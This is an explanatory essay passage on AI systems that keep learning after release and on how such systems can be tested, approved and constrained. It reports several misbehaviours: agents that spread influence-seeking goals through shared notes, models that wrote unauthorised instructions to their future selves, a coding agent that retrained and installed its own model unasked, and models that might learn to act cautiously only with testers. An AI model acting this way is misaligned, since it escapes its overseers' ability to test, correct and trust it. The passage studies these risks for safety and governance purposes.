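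An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. If its instructions to be helpful and to avoid harm conflict, it might decide that one always comes first. According to the post, some agents will probably go further and replace many separate values with one simple principle, as a person might move from ordinary morality to the view that only total welfare matters. This could lead them to care more about animals, or to be willing to kill people to end suffering. Unlike a chatbot without memory, which loses such conclusions when the conversation ends, an agent with memory can store them and act on them for months.

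Goals could spread between agents that share a memory. An agent with the goal of gaining influence would have a reason to write notes that gave other agents the same goal, so such goals might spread more easily than harmless ones. There is a little evidence that models can write notes like these. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that some models in training had put unauthorised instructions into summaries meant for their own later use.

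One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. According to the post, planning often involves questioning intermediate goals, and conflicting instructions or unfamiliar situations could lead an agent to question more basic ones, though it notes that several researchers disagree. Developers might also build agents that don't question their instructions, or regularly train agents to reinforce their original character. The post expresses cautious optimism about such training.

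The available evidence also mostly concerns agents' methods rather than their basic aims. The refund agent seems to have wanted good ratings throughout and to have found a bad way of getting them. The candle agent was trying to do what it was told. Neither result shows an agent revising its basic aims. The post gives reasons to expect such revision, but no experiment in which it happened. Its case is also stronger for changes to weights than for changes to notes. According to the post, all these risks are much more severe when updates are unreadable and can take the model arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested.

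For that reason the post recommends learning through text where possible. A monitoring program could read an agent's notes for signs of a changed goal, and developers could quickly correct an agent that had learned something bad. One reader added that what an agent chooses to remember might reveal its values better than what it says. But text is easy to copy, so an agent that keeps everything it has learned in a few files could use them to start new copies of itself without stealing any weights.

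### Agents that change their own weights

Notes may not be enough for the hardest work, such as inventing new fields. The post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a model would have to keep updating its weights to do this, because it could not hold centuries of unfamiliar knowledge in its input. Byrnes doubts that language models could invent new fields even with such updates. If they can, companies that want an AI system to do cancer research will have a strong reason to let its weights change.

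An agent might also change its weights without anyone deciding that it should. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes an experiment with two copies of one model, both loaded from the same weights file. One copy powered an application that translated plain English into queries in an invented database language. The other powered a coding agent that maintained the application.

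At first, the application got every test query wrong. Irregular, an AI security company, told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect results and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training. The agent traced the fault to the model it shared with the application, trained that model further, and installed the new version. This changed both the application and every later copy of the agent.

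The agent could do this because it had access to the weights and training tools and could install a new model. Agents proposed retraining more often when they had the weights and training tools, and less often when there was a clear fix within the application itself. Capable models sometimes proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole process. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can turn to retraining during a routine job, though the setting made this unusually easy.

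Irregular also showed that such a repair could have side effects. One retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another test, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Someone who asked only for correct database queries would have no reason to check for either. A company that relies on frozen weights therefore has to keep its agents from replacing them, for example by requiring a person to approve any new model before deployment.

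In that experiment the agent used ordinary training software. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a model edited its weights directly. Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B its graded answers to practice maths problems, along with a program that could read and overwrite its weights. They blocked all the usual training methods. One of the tools they supplied replaces a table of weights W with

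W − αuuᵀW

The vector u has length 1 and specifies a direction, and α is the fraction of the table's output in that direction to remove. If the original output is (10, 4), u is (1, 0) and α is 0.3, the new output is (7, 4). The model could look for a direction associated with its mistakes and weaken the output in that direction.

One such mistake was getting stuck in repetition. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. After its best edit, fewer answers ended this way, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. In eight sessions, a proposed edit was first tested on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to keep it. It withdrew five edits and kept three, two of which brought a statistically clear improvement.

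Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The one with 4 billion damaged itself in its own tests and withdrew the changes, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Self-editing therefore seems to require a fairly capable model, but 27 billion weights is modest by current standards. Each session that produced the largest gains took only a few hours on one graphics processor.

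Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another, and the results do not show what a hundred successive edits would do to an agent that rewrites itself throughout its working life. The test before each decision also measured only success at maths, so a self-edited model could pass it after becoming less safe, as other models had after self-training on coding problems.

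## Whether a system that keeps changing can be tested and approved

A model that can rewrite its own weights in a few hours could soon differ from any version that outsiders have tested. Some researchers conclude that a test result is no longer valid once a system learns in use, and that current ways of approving AI don't work for such systems. Others think regulators could approve the learning process itself, if they can check how the system updates, how far it may change and who is monitoring it. The two sides disagree largely about whether anyone can predict how a system might change before its next test.

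### How a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an institute's report on model M describes only M. If M learns in use, customers are soon using a changed version, M′, and then another, M″.

This could happen to CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, without any attack. As it helps security researchers with legitimate work, it gets better at exploiting software flaws, so the original test of its hacking ability goes out of date. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they have a good reason, and usually they do. Updates that reward it for satisfying users would therefore teach it to refuse less often, even when the reason is false. It might also learn to recognise testers by their formal, systematic questions and behave more cautiously with them than with customers.

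Stephanie Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, warns that a model may overfit to tests it takes repeatedly, especially if the results feed back into its learning. Testers could switch off learning during each test and write new questions, but some harmful updates would still pass by chance. If each harmful update has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 64%.

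The amount of testing required is another obstacle. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having a model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Nobody could test each one as thoroughly as a major release is tested now. Chan suggests some checks that take less work, such as classifiers that monitor the model during use and metamorphic testing, which checks that related inputs get suitably related outputs, even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night, even if the laws change. Chan says researchers have not yet applied these checks to systems that keep learning, and that the checks are probably not enough.

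The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests monitoring the model's internal features. If researchers had identified, say, fifty features that produce refusals, a program could check that all fifty were still there after each batch of updates. This check might find damage before the model's behaviour changed, but researchers do not yet have mature methods for tracking such features as a model learns.

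Continued learning also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, gives the example of a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change unintentionally and probably knows less than the developer about how to prevent it. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might control how developers let their models change and might also monitor each customer's version, though monitoring could invade the customer's privacy.

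### Testing where the learning leads

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose testing the trajectory of a system, which is the course its behaviour may take as it learns. At each point they would measure the system's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do).

Before release, testers would put copies of the system through long periods of simulated use. Some copies would receive inputs written by the testers, some would interact with simulated users, and some would choose their own next task. At regular intervals, the testers would pause the learning and measure the system's behaviour. For example, they might give CodeBot six simulated months of work and test its refusals after every simulated week.

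This would partly restore the 3/n argument, with each six-month run counting as one trial. If 3,000 independent runs produced no dangerous version, the testers could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.1% of runs would produce one. With a million customers, that could still mean up to 1,000 dangerous copies. The estimate would also hold only if the simulated users behaved like real ones, and those in the PRISM-X experiment predicted individual people's judgments poorly.

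After release, a second program would forecast how each copy was likely to change. The testers would train it on the simulated runs to predict later behaviour from a system's present state and likely inputs. If it predicted that one customer's CodeBot would stop refusing harmful requests within a month, the developer could pause that copy's learning in time. The program should also report its uncertainty, and warn when a system is becoming unpredictable or its inputs look like an attack.

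There is little evidence so far that this would work. Pacchiardi and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment of their own. Their example of a successful forecast comes from Bigelow and colleagues, who predicted how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its input. The model's weights stayed fixed, so this was much easier than forecasting months of changes to them.

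Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe two reasons why forecasts might fail. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. If a forecast's error doubled every day, measuring the system's starting state ten times as precisely would extend the useful forecast by only 3.3 days. The other is that a system may settle into any of several lasting patterns of behavior. The delivery robot that tried a second corridor might have kept using it if the corridor had been clear, but a bed in the way could have led the robot to avoid that corridor permanently. Testers would never see this in a simulation without beds. They could discover such a problem from a single bad run, but they can't rule it out however many runs go well.

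Developers may be able to choose learning rules whose results are easier to forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend contractive rules, which tend to bring slightly different systems closer together. The wet-floor robot's rule is contractive. Suppose two robots estimate their braking distances as 1.0 m and 1.4 m, then receive the same ten measurements. Each update removes 20% of the remaining difference, so the difference shrinks from 40 cm to about 4 cm. But if both robots had the faulty sensor, they would converge just as predictably on the wrong distance.

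### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorises some changes before they happen. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it lists without seeking new authorisation. FDA staff stressed in a January 2025 webinar that these plans are optional.

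The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan describe each change, explain how the manufacturer will retrain, test and release the new version, and assess the benefits and risks. The plan should also state that the manufacturer will not go ahead with a change that fails its tests if it can't resolve the failure. The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps these three parts.

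One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects almost as many real emergencies as the original. Suppose the original detects 95% of them and the plan permits a loss of two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could reduce the figure to 85%. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous one and the original, which would prevent this decline.

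In the same example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. Although this looks like an improvement, the manufacturer needs new authorisation to market the device for that purpose, because the plan included no way of testing such predictions. The FDA therefore approves specific changes that someone can test, rather than anything the software might learn.

The FDA's guidance covers updates that software makes automatically, and updates that differ between hospitals or patients. The agency says automatic updates add complexity, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on them and discuss them with it early. A device that learned after every patient could therefore qualify in principle, but it would need an automatic test good enough to stop a bad update. Periodic updates fit the guidance more easily, because the manufacturer can test each version before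 any patient depends on it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to put a high-risk system through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, education and law enforcement. If a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial under Article 43(4) if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

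Under Article 15(4), developers of a high-risk system that continues to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a recruitment program learns from how well the people it recommended do in their jobs. It gets no information about good applicants it rejected, so it may go on rejecting people like them.

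Providers do not yet have to meet these high-risk requirements. National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of them. According to the law firm VdA, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. There is therefore little experience of how precisely a provider must describe a change in advance. A statement that the system "will adapt to its users" would presumably be too vague, because it leaves out how the system's performance will change.

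### Weapons that learn in the field

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a member state studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

For a weapon that learns in the field, reviewers would have to predict what it might encounter, how it would change in response, and whether its new behaviour would be lawful. *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* concludes that this may be impossible except for the most tightly constrained systems. Many commentators therefore favour further reviews after deployment, but these could come too late to prevent unlawful use, which is the purpose of Article 36. A weapon that learns something on Monday and is next reviewed on Friday may have operated unlawfully for four days.

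The paper argues that field reviews are lawful only if each one covers both the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review. Suppose a weapon fires at vehicles up to 500 m away, and its software lets it extend this range by at most 20 m a week. If reviewers have checked that it can distinguish military from civilian vehicles at up to 600 m, their review remains valid for five weeks. They would also need limits on every other legally important behaviour the weapon could change. Without such limits, no review schedule would satisfy the condition.

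Even with suitable limits, reviewers might not be able to reach the weapons during combat. Each weapon might also learn something different, so an army that reviews each of its 1,000 weapons every five weeks would need 200 reviews a week. The US Army already has a similar problem with changes that soldiers make to weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* explains that soldiers invalidate a weapon's legal review if they substantially change its intended use or effects, and argues that the Army's central review office can't keep up with innovation in the field.

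In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Hua (2020) is more willing to accept unpredictable weapons. Some scholars argue that it would be unlawful to use a weapon whose behaviour people can neither predict nor understand, because they can't meaningfully control it. Hua replies that the law requires constant care to spare civilians, and that it is far from clear that this duty includes any minimum level of human control. On this view, people need to be able to predict that the weapon will obey the law, but not every choice it will make, much as someone may be confident that a Go program will win without being able to predict its next move.

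Hua would also require designers to make the weapon as likely to comply as is feasible. Trials should include different human operators, because some will trust a faulty machine and others will override a good decision that looks wrong. In the second case, human control could lead to more civilian deaths.

Evidence that the weapon will obey the law is hard to find. A Go program's wins are easy to count, but deciding whether harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage takes human judgment. A weapon that is still learning might also comply in its trials and then do worse a month later. Anyone applying Hua's standard to such a weapon would therefore have to predict what it will learn, as reviewers must under Article 36.

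### Limits on change, logs and rollback

Drift limits require a system to stay within some measured distance of the version that people approved, and to stop or undergo new tests if it goes further. Deciding what to measure is difficult. The distance a system's weights have moved is a poor guide, as shown by the model with two weights, whose training on task B damaged its performance on task A.

| Weights | Distance from tested weights | Output on A (should be 1) | Output on B (should be 0) |
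|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the tested version | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |

A limit of 0.6 would allow the change that halves the output on A and forbid the one that gets both tasks right. Developers could instead limit changes in behaviour, for example by pausing learning if the model refuses fewer harmful test requests. This would catch the kinds of decline the tests measure, but could miss others.

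A limit provides a stronger guarantee if engineers can prove how much harm an update could do. Suppose tests support a failure rate below 0.1%, and no update can add more than 0.001 percentage points to it. The rate would then stay below 0.2% for 100 updates, so engineers would know how long they could rely on the test result. Nobody can currently prove this for a large neural network. Even for the few multipliers in NASA's Moon rocket, checking stability at the limits did not provide a complete proof.

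Logs of what a system learned can help to explain an accident, though they can't prevent one. An investigator can replay the accident with the original weights. If the original version makes the same mistake, the mistake probably didn't depend on later learning. If it doesn't, the investigator can try later snapshots to find when the fault appeared. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends both logs and drift limits, but says neither is fully developed for language models.

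Rollback can restore exactly the weights that people tested, as long as someone has kept them. It can't undo past harm, and the old version may no longer suit the conditions. If a robot on a wet floor went back to its original estimate of 1.0 m, it would again slide 0.6 m too far. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria or a plan for restoring an earlier version. For machines like this robot, the plan should include checking that the earlier version is still safe where the machine now works.

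### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also let the learning system keep changing and add a simpler, fixed controller to prevent a particular accident. Suppose a delivery robot travels near a staircase at its full speed of 1.5 m a second. On the most slippery floor in its tests, it needs 2.0 m to stop, and it travels another 0.15 m in the 0.1 seconds the backup controller takes to react. The backup therefore applies the brakes whenever the robot is heading for the stairs at full speed and comes within 2.15 m of them.

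The backup works whatever the learning system has learned, provided that the learning system can't switch it off. Engineers can check the backup thoroughly because it uses only the robot's speed and distance from the stairs. It could still let the robot approach the stairs slowly and work near them, because halving the robot's speed cuts its stopping distance to a quarter.

The guarantee still depends on the brakes, the sensors and the floor. If somebody spilled oil and the robot needed 3.0 m to stop, it would go over the edge. The backup should have its own sensor, since a fault in a shared one could give both controllers wrong readings. It should also take over automatically, because a person may not remember to step in. The pilot of X-15-3 could have disengaged the adaptive system but apparently forgot to.

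Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had disabled in the Tempe car, prevented most of the collisions in Volvo's simulations. Uber's software was not learning on the road, but a separate braking system could also protect against the mistakes of a driving system that learns. Volvo's braking did not prevent every simulated collision, so even a good backup may act too late.

A backup is much harder to design when nobody can define the danger precisely. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that shielding, which blocks actions that would break a formal safety rule, doesn't transfer easily to general-purpose models. A separate program could block an office agent's payments above £500 unless a person approved them, but no comparably simple rule would stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice to the 2% of users who reward such advice.
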